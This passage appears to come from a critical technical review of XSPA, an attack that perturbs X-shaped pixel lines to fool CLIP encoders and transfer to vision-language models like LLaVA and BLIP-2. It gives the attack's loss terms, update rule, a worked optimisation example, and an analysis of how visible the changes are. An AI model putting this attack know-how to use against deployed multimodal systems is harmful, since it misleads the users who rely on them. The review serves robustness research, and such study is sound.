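Alignment with the squares also affects how well an adversarial block works when it is moved. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, studied changes confined to individual squares. According to *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), they showed that shifting an adversarial block by a single pixel could sharply reduce its success. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), from the same line of work, adds that a perturbation made for one position also works at other positions in the same image, as long as it stays aligned with the squares.

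Both findings follow from the encoder applying the same matrix to every square. A block that fills one square produces the same token when moved to any other square, apart from the position vector, but shifting it by one pixel pairs each colour value with a different row of the matrix.

These blocks contain 256 pixels, 16 times the largest budget of Botocan and colleagues, and whether spreading or concentrating the changes works better may depend on the budget. *Patch-Fool* (2022) supports that possibility, finding that the share of pixels changed within each square and the strength of those changes seem to be key factors in whether vision transformers or convolutional networks are more vulnerable.

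Botocan and colleagues propose that kernel size explains the results for ALIGN, whose EfficientNet encoder uses 3-by-3 kernels that a 3-by-3 block can fill. The success rate of targeted block attacks rose from 58 per cent with 4 pixels to 71 per cent with 9, but only to 74 per cent with 16. They suggest that an attacker could work out a hidden model's kernel size by finding where the gains slow down.

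The evidence for this is weak. The gain might slow down after 9 pixels anyway, because going from 4 to 9 more than doubles the number of changed pixels and going from 9 to 16 does not. Scattered pixels also improved between 4 and 9, from 57 to 64 per cent, without filling any kernel, and beyond 9 pixels the two curves rose at a similar rate. ResNet-50 is also convolutional, yet blocks were not the best arrangement against it.

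Botocan and colleagues attribute VAN's resistance to its dilated convolutions, whose kernels leave gaps between the pixels they sample, so a solid block fills less of each kernel. That could explain why solid shapes did no better than random search on VAN, but not why scattered pixels also had their lowest success there.

### Why the ranking of models is uncertain

Botocan and colleagues conclude that multimodal models are more vulnerable to these attacks than ImageNet classifiers, and they suspect a trade-off between robustness and the ability to handle new categories. Sampling error probably does not explain the gap between success rates of 68 per cent on CLIP and at most 45 per cent on ResNet-50. With 100 images, a success rate of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 60 per cent.

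The cause is much less certain, because the models also differ in how well they classify clean images. CLIP is right on 56 per cent of them and ResNet-50 on 81 per cent. Attacking only correctly classified images ensures that every model starts with the right answer, but not with the same margin over the next most likely label. A model that often misclassifies ImageNet photographs may also be only narrowly right on many of the others, so that a small change to the image is enough to change the label.

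The overall ranking fits this concern fairly well. Botocan and colleagues rank the models, from most to least robust, as VAN, ResNet-50, AltCLIP, GroupViT, CLIP and ALIGN. Clean accuracy gives the same order, except for GroupViT and the near-tie between VAN and ResNet-50. GroupViT has by far the lowest clean accuracy, so it would rank last if accuracy alone determined robustness. It may rank higher because the 32 per cent of images it classifies correctly are unusually easy. Botocan and colleagues instead credit its design, in which extra tokens learn to group related parts of the image and may learn to avoid disturbed parts.

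Each model was also tested on a different sample of 100 images. ResNet-50 and VAN had been trained on the test categories, whereas the multimodal models matched images to label texts. A fairer comparison would use images that all six models classify correctly, compare those with similar margins, and include an ImageNet classifier built on the same encoder as one of the multimodal models.

The claim that convolutional encoders make multimodal models more vulnerable is based on ALIGN alone. For larger changes, however, where an attacker controls whole squares of the image, Gu and colleagues found that vision transformers are more vulnerable than comparable convolutional networks. They also found that attention can largely ignore squares with natural corruption such as noise, so a transformer's resistance to accidental damage is a poor guide to its resistance to an attack.

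### The X among fixed shapes

XSPA does not choose which pixels to change, because its X covers the same pixels in every image. Hu and colleagues compared shapes and geometries by attacking the surrogate, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, on 300 COCO images with 100 optimisation steps.

Hu and colleagues compared the X with six other shapes, using 1,532 pixels for every shape. The X had the highest untargeted success, both on all 300 images and on a held-out subset of 240. The subset is a useful check because a shape tuned on some images might do well only on those. But they don't state the size of the lead or its uncertainty in the text, so the ranking supports only the claim that the X did better than these six shapes on one encoder.

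A long, thin shape reaches many tokens. On a 384-by-384 image with 16-pixel squares, an X made of two corner-to-corner lines would pass through at least 48 of the 576 squares. A solid block of about 1,532 pixels, 39 by 39, would touch between 9 and 16. This difference could make the X more effective, but comparing whole shapes does not isolate that effect, since shapes also differ in which parts of the photograph they cover.

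Hu and colleagues then varied the X. Moving its centre or changing the angles of its lines made little difference, but widening the lines or reducing the spacing between changed pixels sharply increased the success rate of untargeted attacks. They conclude that the density of the changed pixels is the geometric factor that matters most.

Wider lines and closer spacing also change more pixels, however, so those tests did not hold the budget constant. They mainly show that a larger budget makes the attack stronger, which would be true of almost any shape. The results for centre and angle are better evidence about geometry. If the X worked mainly because its crossing point fell on an object in the middle of the photograph, moving the centre should have weakened the attack considerably.

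### Letting the gradient choose the pixels

The most informative comparison in XSPA replaces the X with saliency Top-k, which uses the gradient to pick a different set of 1,532 pixels for each image. The loss, number of steps, step size and magnitude bound stay the same, so a difference in success shows how much it helps to choose pixels for each image. Hu and colleagues ran each method three times on the same 300 images, with different random seeds.

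| Support | Targeted success, three runs | Targeted mean | Untargeted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Top-k | 94.67%, 94.00%, 94.67% | 94.44% | 94.78% |
| X | 83.00%, 83.00%, 84.33% | 83.44% | 86.78% |

Top-k beat the X by 11.00 percentage points in targeted attacks (95 per cent confidence interval 7.78 to 14.44) and by 8.00 points in untargeted ones (5.00 to 11.11). In targeted attacks, the X failed on about 50 of the 300 images and Top-k on about 17.

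The statistics are sound for these images and this encoder. Three runs on 300 images give 900 results per method, but results for the same image are not independent. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole images, keeping all the runs for an image together. They also compared the two methods within each run, using the images where only one succeeded. After correction for testing three runs, the largest p-value was below 0.00001 for targeted success and below 0.001 for untargeted success.

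An attack took about 12.5 seconds per image with Top-k, barely longer than the 12.4 seconds with the X, because finding the largest gradients adds very little time to the 100 steps of optimisation. An attacker with white-box access to the surrogate would therefore not gain meaningful speed by choosing the X. The two supports have different strengths in visual quality.

The 11-point advantage probably understates how much choosing pixels can help. Top-k chooses its pixels once, using the gradient on the clean image. That gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but the attack changes colours by up to a quarter of the full range. Sparse-PGD, which keeps revising its selection as the colours change, might find better pixels, but Hu and colleagues' matched comparison does not include it.

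Top-k's lead is compatible with the finding that the centre and angle of the X hardly matter, because the geometry tests report averages over many images. Moving the X may make the attack easier on some photographs and harder on others, leaving the average almost unchanged, whereas Top-k can use the best positions it finds in each photograph.

Pixels can also be chosen by how visually prominent their surroundings are. *Sparse Adversarial Patch Attack and Robustness Evaluation Algorithm for Vision-Language Models* proposes scattering the changed pixels through parts of the image that are not prominent, where they should be harder to notice. It claims high targeted success on LLaVA and BLIP-2 with under 1 per cent of the pixels changed, but describes its experiments as preliminary, so it is much weaker evidence than the matched comparison of Top-k and the X.

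### What a fixed shape can test

XSPA draws a narrower conclusion in its revised appendix than in its main text. There it describes the X shape as a controlled stress test, effective but not the strongest way to choose which pixels to change at the same budget.

An attacker who can change any 1,532 pixels could always choose the X, so the X's success rate is a lower limit on what that attacker could achieve with the same optimiser and magnitude bound. The X's success rate of 83 per cent shows that the surrogate is vulnerable even when the attacker cannot look for its most sensitive pixels. This is stronger evidence that the model is vulnerable than the same rate from Top-k would be, although the X is a weaker attack.

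Keeping the positions constant also makes some comparisons between encoders easier to interpret. If Top-k succeeds more often on one encoder than on another, the first encoder may be more fragile, or its gradients may be a better guide to which pixels matter. A fixed shape rules out the second explanation, though the optimiser that chooses the colours may still suit one encoder better.

The same restriction makes the X a poor test of whether a model is safe. On roughly one image in nine, Top-k reached its target where the X on average did not, and a defence tested only against the X could miss all of those cases. A defence designed specifically for the X could do even worse. For instance, repainting the two lines from the surrounding pixels would offer no protection if the attacker changed the same number of pixels elsewhere.

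## How a perturbation is computed to affect several tasks

The X fixes which pixels may change, and XSPA chooses their 4,596 colour values by gradient descent on a single loss. This loss combines an ordinary attack on CLIP's label with terms built from texts that resemble captions and answers. The extra terms are meant to make the perturbation disrupt text generation as well as classification.

### Drawing the X

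Hu and colleagues define the X by its centre, the angles of its two lines, their length relative to the shorter side of the image, and their width. Software draws the two centre lines pixel by pixel and widens them. This gives a mask M, which is 1 on the X and 0 elsewhere, and the altered image is

x_adv = clip(x + M ⊙ δ, 0, 1)

Multiplying by the mask removes any change outside the X. The clip keeps every colour value valid, so a white pixel cannot get brighter.

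Hu and colleagues do not state the length and width behind the 1,532 pixels, but two full diagonals of a 384-by-384 image, each two pixels wide, would give that number. They contain 2 × 384 × 2 = 1,536 pixels, or 1,532 if they share four at the centre. For a 224-by-224 image, the same rule gives 892 pixels, or 1.78 per cent, while Hu and colleagues report 1.76 per cent, so their construction may differ slightly.

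In the reconstruction, a few pixels can also reach many patch tokens. The two diagonals each run through 24 squares and share none, so they cover the 48 of 576 squares mentioned earlier. Changing 1 per cent of the pixels therefore directly alters about 8 per cent of the patch tokens, with roughly an eighth of the pixels changed in each of those squares. Single stray pixels can also land in neighbouring squares where a line passes a corner. Self-attention can then spread the change to the other tokens.

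Scattering 1,532 pixels at random would reach more tokens than an X does. It would touch about 536 squares, but with fewer than three changed pixels in each on average. The advantage of full diagonals is that they still cross many squares when another model resizes the image. On an n by n grid with n even, they cross 2n of the n² squares. That is 48 of 576 for LLaVA-1.5 and 32 of 256 for the ViT-L version of BLIP-2, as long as preprocessing keeps the whole image.

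### The classification loss

The attack lowers the loss

L = λ_clip L_clip + λ_tar L_tar + λ_src L_src + L_smooth

where each λ is a weight. L_smooth discourages large or abrupt colour changes along the X. The other three terms depend only on v, the surrogate's image vector scaled to length 1.

L_clip uses the label scores z_k = ⟨v, t_k⟩/τ, where ⟨v, t_k⟩ is the cosine between the image vector and the text vector for label k. Dividing by τ does the same job as CLIP's multiplication by a factor of up to 100. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin between the true label y and its closest rival:

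L_clip = z_y − max z_k, over all k other than y

In the earlier example with dog, cat and bus, the margin is 2 for the clean image and −2 after the shift. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The attacker does not have to choose a wrong label in advance, because the maximum selects the highest-scoring one at every step.

For a targeted attack, L_clip is the cross-entropy, or minus the natural logarithm of the target label's probability. In the same example, the loss for the target "cat" starts at 2.13 and ends at 0.13. The loss for the target "bus" starts at 13.1, because the initial probability of "bus" is about two in a million.

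Even after the image is misclassified, the margin loss keeps pushing the image vector away from the true label because it has no lower bound, which may help the perturbation work on another model. The cross-entropy gradient instead shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, so the text terms have more influence on the remaining updates.

### Texts written for captions and answers

Hu and colleagues build a pool of target texts p₁, p₂ and so on, and a pool of source texts q₁, q₂ and so on. They draw on target labels, on changes in what a caption might describe, and on changes in the answers to questions. For an attack that turns a dog into a cat, the target pool might include "a cat asleep on a sofa" and the source pool "a dog running on grass", though these are invented examples. With f_t as the surrogate's text encoder, the two losses are

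L_tar = −(1/N_t) Σ ⟨v, f_t(p_u)⟩

L_src = (1/N_s) Σ ⟨v, f_t(q_w)⟩

Lowering the first draws the image vector towards the N_t target texts, and lowering the second pushes it away from the N_s source texts.

Including whole sentences is reasonable because changing a CLIP label only requires moving the image vector along the difference between two label vectors. Other features, such as the grass or the running, may survive, and a captioning model could use them to describe the original scene. Sentences about a different scene can shift those features too. Hu and colleagues argue that because one frozen text encoder processes all the texts, the texts define a common direction of meaning that is not specific to any one task.

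However, the formulas limit how much the pools can add. An average of inner products equals the inner product with the average vector, so a large pool has the same effect as one averaged text. Averaging keeps what the sentences share and partly cancels the details that differ. If λ_tar and λ_src are equal, the two terms together form a margin between an average source text and an average target text. This is the same kind of signal as the untargeted classification loss, with different texts in place of the labels, so pools that mostly repeat the label names will add little.

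The weights set each pool's influence and change once, after the first γN of the N steps. Hu and colleagues emphasise classification early, to stabilise the direction of the attack, and strengthen the text terms later, to encourage transfer across tasks. They use 200 steps in the main experiments, twice as many as in the comparison with saliency Top-k.

The weights, the switching point γ and the texts in the pools are unpublished. The missing weights matter because the classification scores are divided by τ and the text terms are not. If that division multiplies cosines by about 100, the classification gradient can be around a hundred times larger than the gradient from the pools, and the pools would have almost no effect unless their weights compensated.

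### One step of the attack

Each iteration computes a gradient g, adds it to a running memory m, and updates the perturbation:

g = ∇L(D(x_adv)), taken with respect to δ

m ← μm + g / mean(|g|)

δ ← M ⊙ clip(δ − α sign(m), −ε, ε)

Here D randomly resizes and pads the image, and μ sets how much of the old memory to keep. In the matched experiment, the step size α is 0.03 and the magnitude bound ε is 0.25. The formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

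A toy example with a two-dimensional image vector shows how a text leads to a change in colour. The image vector is v = (0.8, 0.6), with one source text at (1, 0) and one target text at (0, 1). Both text terms have a weight of 1, and there is no classification loss, smoothness term or random resizing. Three colour values can affect v: a and b on the X, and c outside it.

1. The loss is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Its gradient with respect to v is (1, −1), so the loss pulls v in the opposite direction, (−1, 1), away from the source and towards the target. Because v keeps length 1, it can only rotate, and the loss initially falls by 1.4 per radian.
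2. Suppose that raising a by one unit would rotate v by 0.5 radians towards the target, raising b would rotate it by 0.2 radians away, and raising c would rotate it by 0.9 radians towards. Multiplying by −1.4 gives gradients of −0.7 for a, +0.28 for b and −1.26 for c. The mask sets the last one to zero, even though c would have been the most useful value to change.
3. The memory starts empty, so after the first iteration m has the same signs as the gradient, negative for a and positive for b.
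4. The update moves each value by 0.03 against its sign. This raises a by 0.03 and lowers b by 0.03.
5. Both changes are on the X and within the bound, so the projection back onto the allowed set leaves them as they are.

The image vector has rotated by 0.021 radians, or 1.2 degrees, to about (0.787, 0.617), and the loss has fallen to 0.171. If the sensitivities stayed the same, v would become closer to the target than to the source on the seventh step, when both changes had reached 0.21. On the ninth step both would hit the limit of 0.25.

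The sign step moves b as far as a, although b has less than half the effect. This suits a magnitude bound, which limits each value separately, so moving b less would not allow a to move further. Weak effects also add up across thousands of values. If 4,596 values all changed by 0.25 in the right direction, an average sensitivity of only 0.000024 radians per unit would produce the 1.6-degree rotation that turned "dog" into "cat" in the earlier example. Real sensitivities change as the image changes, so the attack recalculates the gradient at every step.

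### What momentum and random resizing add

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) added momentum to iterative attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Without it, an iterative attack follows only the latest gradient and can come to depend on quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. The memory of earlier gradients makes the updates steadier. If a colour value has a normalised gradient of +1 and then −0.4, and μ is 1, the memory is still +0.6 and the value keeps moving in the same direction. Dong and colleagues normalise each gradient because its size varies between iterations, and an unusually large one could otherwise dominate the memory.

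Random resizing is another way to address the same overfitting. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) enlarged 299-pixel images to a random size below 330 pixels, then placed them at random positions in a 330-pixel frame padded with zeros. They did this with probability one half at each step, so the perturbation had to work at several sizes and positions.

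They measured the two techniques separately and together, using dense perturbations of up to 15/255. All the attacks in the table succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images against the surrogate, Inception-v3, so the differences come from how well the attacks transfer to other models. The last column shows results for a version of Inception-v3 trained partly on adversarial images made on other networks.

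| Method | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| With random resizing | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| With momentum | 36.6% | 8.9% |
| With both | 63.9% | 14.3% |

These were convolutional classifiers. For a vision transformer, resizing also moves the X relative to the grid of squares. A one-pixel shift can make a block tuned to one square ineffective, so varying the alignment may help XSPA carry over to encoders with 14-pixel squares.

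Resizing does not always improve transfer. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that it raised average transfer from 44.0 to 58.6 per cent when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0 to 65.7 per cent when the surrogate was adversarially trained. They suggest that resizing distorts any surrogate's gradient but averages away noise only where the gradient is noisy. Resizing should therefore help with an ordinary OpenCLIP encoder, but Jiang and Chen tested dense attacks on classifiers, and a two-pixel line may respond differently because resizing blends it with its surroundings.

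### Every gradient comes from the surrogate

XSPA takes no gradients from captioning or question-answering models and never uses their outputs to adjust the perturbation. The texts in its pools resemble captions and answers, but only the surrogate's text encoder processes them.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two ways to control a generator's response. One pulls the image's vector towards the vector of a target text, and the other pulls it towards the vector of a target image generated from that text. Both attacks were dense, with a bound of 8/255. The scores below measure how similar the model's response was to the target text, averaged over several CLIP text encoders.

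| Model | Clean image | Pulled towards text | Pulled towards image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The text method did worse on all four models and had almost no effect on LLaVA. (Its BLIP-2 scores match those for the older BLIP model in every column, so one set may have been copied by mistake.) XSPA's target term is a version of this weaker method that uses an average of several texts.

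The ranking was reversed on the surrogate itself, CLIP ViT-B/32. The text method raised the image's similarity to the target text to 0.570, while a picture generated from that text scored only 0.313. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to image-text similarity. The attack may move the image to a part of the vector space where no ordinary picture lies, so another model is unlikely to interpret it as the target. When they also used the generator's responses to refine the image-based attack, LLaVA's score rose from 0.400 to 0.542. XSPA does not use these responses.

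Another obstacle is that XSPA's text terms act on the pooled vector, whereas LLaVA receives patch tokens. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a loss on the class token with one on the patch tokens. They calculate that, if each loss disturbs its own target by the same amount, the class-token attack passes on at most about 3/√n as much disturbance to the language model as the patch-token attack, where n is the number of patch tokens. This limit is 19 per cent for 256 tokens and 12.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5's 576. It is a rough guide because it assumes equal disturbance, but they also measured much smaller changes in the patch tokens when the attack targeted the class token.

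*VEAttack* and *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) attack the visual tokens directly, making them as different as possible from the clean image's tokens. With dense changes of at most 4/255, *VEAttack* reports reductions of up to 94.5 per cent in captioning performance and 75.7 per cent in question answering. It computes the perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder family that its main target models use, so the attack transfers between more similar models than XSPA's does. Maximising the difference between tokens can make a caption wrong, but it does not steer the model towards a particular object, which XSPA's target texts are supposed to do.

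The direct way to test whether those texts help is to remove them. In the first version of the XSPA paper, Hu and colleagues removed only the smoothness terms. In the revised version, they compare sets of losses and report that no alternative wins on all three measures. A simpler loss could still do better on one or two of them, and the comparison does not isolate the value of the cross-task terms. A clearer test would set both text weights to zero, keep the pixels and number of steps the same, and compare the captions and answers that the six generators produce.

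## Imperceptibility: smoothness penalties and what the visual measures show

Hu and colleagues added the remaining term in XSPA's loss, L_smooth, to prevent strong oscillations along the X and keep the perturbation visually subtle. The title of their paper calls the attack imperceptible, but a perturbation that changes few pixels, or changes each pixel only slightly, can still be easy to see. Its visibility depends partly on the image around the changed pixels.

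Suppose an attacker turns one pixel of plain blue sky white, raising its three colour values by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. In another photograph, the attacker changes 1,000 pixels of foliage by 0.03 in every colour. The first attack changes a thousandth as many pixels and causes about a third as much L2 distortion, but a viewer is more likely to notice it because nothing else in the sky looks like the white pixel.

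Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, use one photograph altered in three ways to show that changing fewer pixels does not necessarily make an alteration harder to see. Changing 0.04 per cent of the pixels, with any colour allowed, left clearly visible dots. Changing 2.7 per cent under a single magnitude bound for the whole image was also clearly visible. Changing 2.7 per cent under limits that depended on the local texture was not visible, in their judgement. They relied on their own inspection of example images and did not test other viewers.

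Changing only a few pixels does not guarantee that people will still see the same object. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. In one, they changed about 4 per cent of the pixels in images of handwritten digits (roughly 31 of 784), choosing the changes to mislead people as well as the network. Participants named the right digit only 3 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that ordinary attacks usually mislead people, since they aren't designed to. Conversely, slightly rotating or shifting a 32-by-32 photograph can change over 3,000 of its 3,072 colour values and leave it looking much the same.

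### What the two penalties measure

L_smooth is a weighted sum of two penalties. The magnitude penalty is the average squared change over all pixels on the X:

L_mag = mean of ‖δᵢ‖²

The line penalty is the average squared difference between consecutive pixels along each centre line, averaged over the two lines:

L_line = mean of ‖δₙ − δₙ₋₁‖²

The table works both out for four neighbouring pixels on one line, using a single colour.

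| Changes to the four pixels | Magnitude penalty | Line penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.053 |
| 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The magnitude penalty is the same in every row because squaring removes the sign. The line penalty rises with every reversal because each jump between 0.2 and −0.2 adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the sum that is averaged over the three neighbouring pairs.

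Neither penalty depends on the underlying photograph, so a change of 0.2 is penalised equally in foliage and in clear sky. The line penalty also compares changed pixels only with each other, not with the unchanged pixels beside them. A steady change of 0.2 along both lines therefore has a line penalty of zero, although on a plain background it would produce an evenly brighter X with sharp edges. The alternating pattern has the highest penalty but might be harder to see from a normal distance, where the eye blurs neighbouring pixels together. The line penalty therefore makes the perturbation smoother, but not necessarily harder to notice.

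The magnitude penalty did not keep the changes small either. The root-mean-square change inside the X was about 49/255, so the penalty was at least 59 per cent of the highest value the bound allows. A larger weight would presumably have reduced the changes.

### Limits tied to local texture

Croce and Hein instead restrict each pixel according to its surroundings. For each colour value, they calculate the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and again over the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. They take the square root of the smaller result and call it σ. The new colour value must then satisfy

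y = (1 + λσ)x, with λ between −κ and κ

where x is the original value and κ sets the overall strength. All three colours of a pixel share the same λ, so the change mostly affects brightness instead of hue.

In a uniform patch of sky, both standard deviations are zero, so σ is zero and the pixel can't change. The same holds along a perfectly vertical or horizontal edge, where the pixel matches its neighbours in one direction. For a leaf, suppose the pixel has the value 0.5, its horizontal neighbours 0.3 and 0.7, and its vertical neighbours 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviations are 0.163 and 0.082, and σ is the square root of the smaller one, or 0.286. With κ at 0.4, which Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, the pixel may change by 0.4 × 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.057, or about 15 steps out of 255, whereas XSPA allows 64 steps at every pixel.

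*GreedyFool* (2020) bases a similar method on texture masking, the theory that people are less sensitive to changes in textured regions than in smooth ones. It measures texture by the standard deviation of a pixel and its eight neighbours. In its demonstration, altering a 3-by-3 block by 100 steps was easy to see in a smooth region and hard to recognise in a textured one.

Hiding the changes makes the attack weaker. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 88 per cent of clean images correctly. With 10 pixels and no limit on colour, their best attack reduced its accuracy to 2.2 per cent. Under the texture limits, the best attack reduced it only to 27.6 per cent, even with 100 pixels.

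A fixed shape is poorly suited to this kind of limit. An attack that chooses its pixels can avoid flat areas such as the sky, but the X crosses whatever lies on its two lines. Under Croce and Hein's rule, any part of the X over a flat background would have to stay unchanged.

### Why removing the penalties weakened the attack

When Hu and colleagues removed each penalty in turn, attack success fell, although restraining the perturbation should make an attack less successful. They attacked OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 300 images with the settings of their main experiments, so the success rates are not comparable with the 83 per cent from the later comparison with Top-k. Lower is better in the last three columns.

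| Version | Success | Perturbation magnitude | General smoothness score | Line smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 70.00% | 0.1535 | 0.0086 | 0.2091 |
| No magnitude penalty | 59.33% | 0.1553 | 0.0063 | 0.2103 |
| No line penalty | 55.67% | 0.1551 | 0.0023 | 0.2155 |

Adding a penalty cannot improve the best attainable attack loss, because the same perturbations are allowed with or without it. The higher success rate must therefore come from the penalties helping the optimiser find better perturbations. Hu and colleagues likewise say that the penalties stabilise the optimisation.

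The random resizing at each step may explain part of this. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a rapidly alternating pattern partly cancels out, while a smooth one survives. A smoothness penalty could keep the optimiser from making changes that vanish at the next size. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but they could by repeating the ablation without resizing or by running the unpenalised attack from several random starts.

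Chance is a less likely explanation, because the gaps amount to 32 and 43 of the 300 images, and XSPA's success varied by less than 1.5 points between random seeds in the later experiments. But Hu and colleagues report only one result for each version and did not remove both penalties together.

The other columns provide little evidence that the penalties hide the perturbation. Removing the magnitude penalty raised the magnitude by only about 1 per cent, and removing the line penalty raised the line score by 3 per cent. The general smoothness score improved in both cases, falling to about a quarter of its original value without the line penalty. Hu and colleagues do not define this score, so it's unclear why it fell while the other measures rose. On these figures, the penalties mainly help the attack succeed.

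The magnitude bound has a much larger effect. As Hu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget within the same X, success rose steadily from 23 to 70 per cent, and the pixel changes grew larger. Lowering the bound would make the X fainter but much less effective.

### The X and Top-k on four visual measures

In their revised appendix, Hu and colleagues compare altered images with the originals on four measures. PSNR and the mean absolute change depend only on the size of the changes, not on where they are. The other two are meant to reflect how images look.

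SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows and averages the results, with 1 meaning identical. Within each window it compares average brightness, contrast and local pattern. The part for contrast and pattern is

(2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the original and altered windows, σ_xy is their covariance, and c is a small constant, usually 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one pixel in a 7-by-7 window changes by 0.2, which adds about 0.0008 to the variance. In plain sky, σ_x² and σ_xy are zero and the score falls to 0.0009/0.0017, or 0.53. In foliage with a variance of 0.02, if the pixel started at the window's average, the score is 0.0409/0.0417, or 0.98. SSIM thus allows for texture, which PSNR does not.

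LPIPS passes both images through a neural network, here AlexNet, and measures how far apart their internal features are. Lower values mean greater similarity.

| Measure | X | Saliency Top-k | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.973 | 0.961 | X |
| LPIPS | 0.065 | 0.086 | X |
| PSNR | 34.17 dB | 34.60 dB | Top-k |
| Mean absolute change | 0.00180 | 0.00168 | Top-k |

All four differences are larger than sampling error would explain. Top-k succeeds more often and causes slightly less total distortion, while the X preserves local structure better. Hu and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

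The arrangement of the pixels may explain much of the X's lead on SSIM. Neighbouring pixels in a line share most of their SSIM windows, so a line affects fewer windows than the same number of isolated pixels. With 7-by-7 windows, an X of two full diagonals, each two pixels wide, would touch about 7 per cent of the windows in a 384-by-384 image, while the same number of pixels scattered at random would touch about 40 per cent. Top-k's pixels probably cluster on sensitive parts of the image, so they likely touch fewer windows than randomly scattered pixels would.

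This also means that a high average can hide severe local damage. Every window that the X does not touch scores exactly 1, so if the X touches 7 per cent of windows, an overall score of 0.973 means those windows average only about 0.6. SSIM also does not measure how damaged windows line up. Cutting the X into short pieces and scattering them over similar backgrounds would leave the score almost unchanged, although a viewer would probably find the intact X easier to spot.

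The evidence that these measures match human judgement comes mostly from dense attacks. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked 18 people to rate 360 altered images beside the originals, on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". SSIM correlated with the average ratings at 0.936. All six attacks were gradient-based and spread changes across the image, so the result doesn't show that SSIM works for a thin line. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS based on AlexNet, the version that Hu and colleagues used, correlates well with how visible people find adversarial changes. Its attacks included dense noise, compression effects, spatial distortion and recolouring, but no sparse changes.

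LPIPS has another weakness here because it relies on a neural network, which may itself fail on some inputs. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) investigates whether imperceptible changes can reverse such a metric's results.

### GPT-4o's naturalness ratings

Hu and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate naturalness on a four-point scale. Clean images averaged 3.65, and images altered by XSPA averaged between 2.71 and 2.89, depending on the encoder under attack. Images altered by the three comparison attacks scored between 1.78 and 2.32.

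GPT-4o therefore rated XSPA's images as more natural than those from the alternative attacks, but those attacks add shadows or change the lighting across a scene, so the comparison is weak evidence that XSPA is imperceptible. The comparison with clean images is more relevant. XSPA's images scored 0.76 to 0.94 points lower, whereas a perturbation that GPT-4o could not detect should have made almost no difference.

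Even that drop is difficult to interpret. GPT-4o is a vision-language model, so the perturbation might lower its rating by disturbing its reading of the scene, without making the X stand out. GPT-4o was also asked to judge physical consistency and adversarial plausibility along with visual naturalness, and a single score doesn't separate the three. Hu and colleagues have not checked the ratings against human ones.

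### What people notice in sparse changes

The closest human evidence comes from *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The study tested when people first notice that an image has changed, and it included sparse changes. Participants saw a 299-by-299 photograph and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change one step at a time, up to 128 of 255 steps for the patterns below. They stopped when the image looked just noticeably different, and could go back to the original at any time. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks.

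Many participants never noticed a change to one colour value of one pixel, even at full strength. They noticed changes to larger groups of pixels much sooner.

| Photograph | What changed | Pixels | Median step at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red value of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of scattered pixels | 96 | 31 |
| Panda | All three colours of a central square | 10,201 | 6 |
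| Panda | All three colours of the whole image | 89,401 | 9.5 |
| Cat | Red value of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red value of pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All three colours of a central 8-by-12 block | 96 | 35 |
| Cat | All three colours of a central square | 10,201 | 12 |

Position matters even when the number of changed values is the same. People noticed changes around the cat's eyes at 37 steps, but noticed scattered pixels only at 62. They also noticed a changed square on the panda sooner than a change to the whole photograph, although the square altered far fewer pixels. Sen and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white panda made the square's boundary stand out. The X also has long boundaries between changed and unchanged pixels.

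XSPA changes 1,532 pixels by an average of about 44 steps per colour, while changes to 96 scattered pixels were noticeable at 31 steps. XSPA's changes also cover about ten times the share of the image. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tested, the 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes) was closest to human judgement. For the changes in the table, the 3-norm ranges from about 190 to 610 at the median point of noticing. For XSPA, it is at least about 810, calculated from the published averages. The image sizes differ and the 3-norm is only an approximate guide, but on this evidence most people comparing an XSPA image with the original would see the difference.

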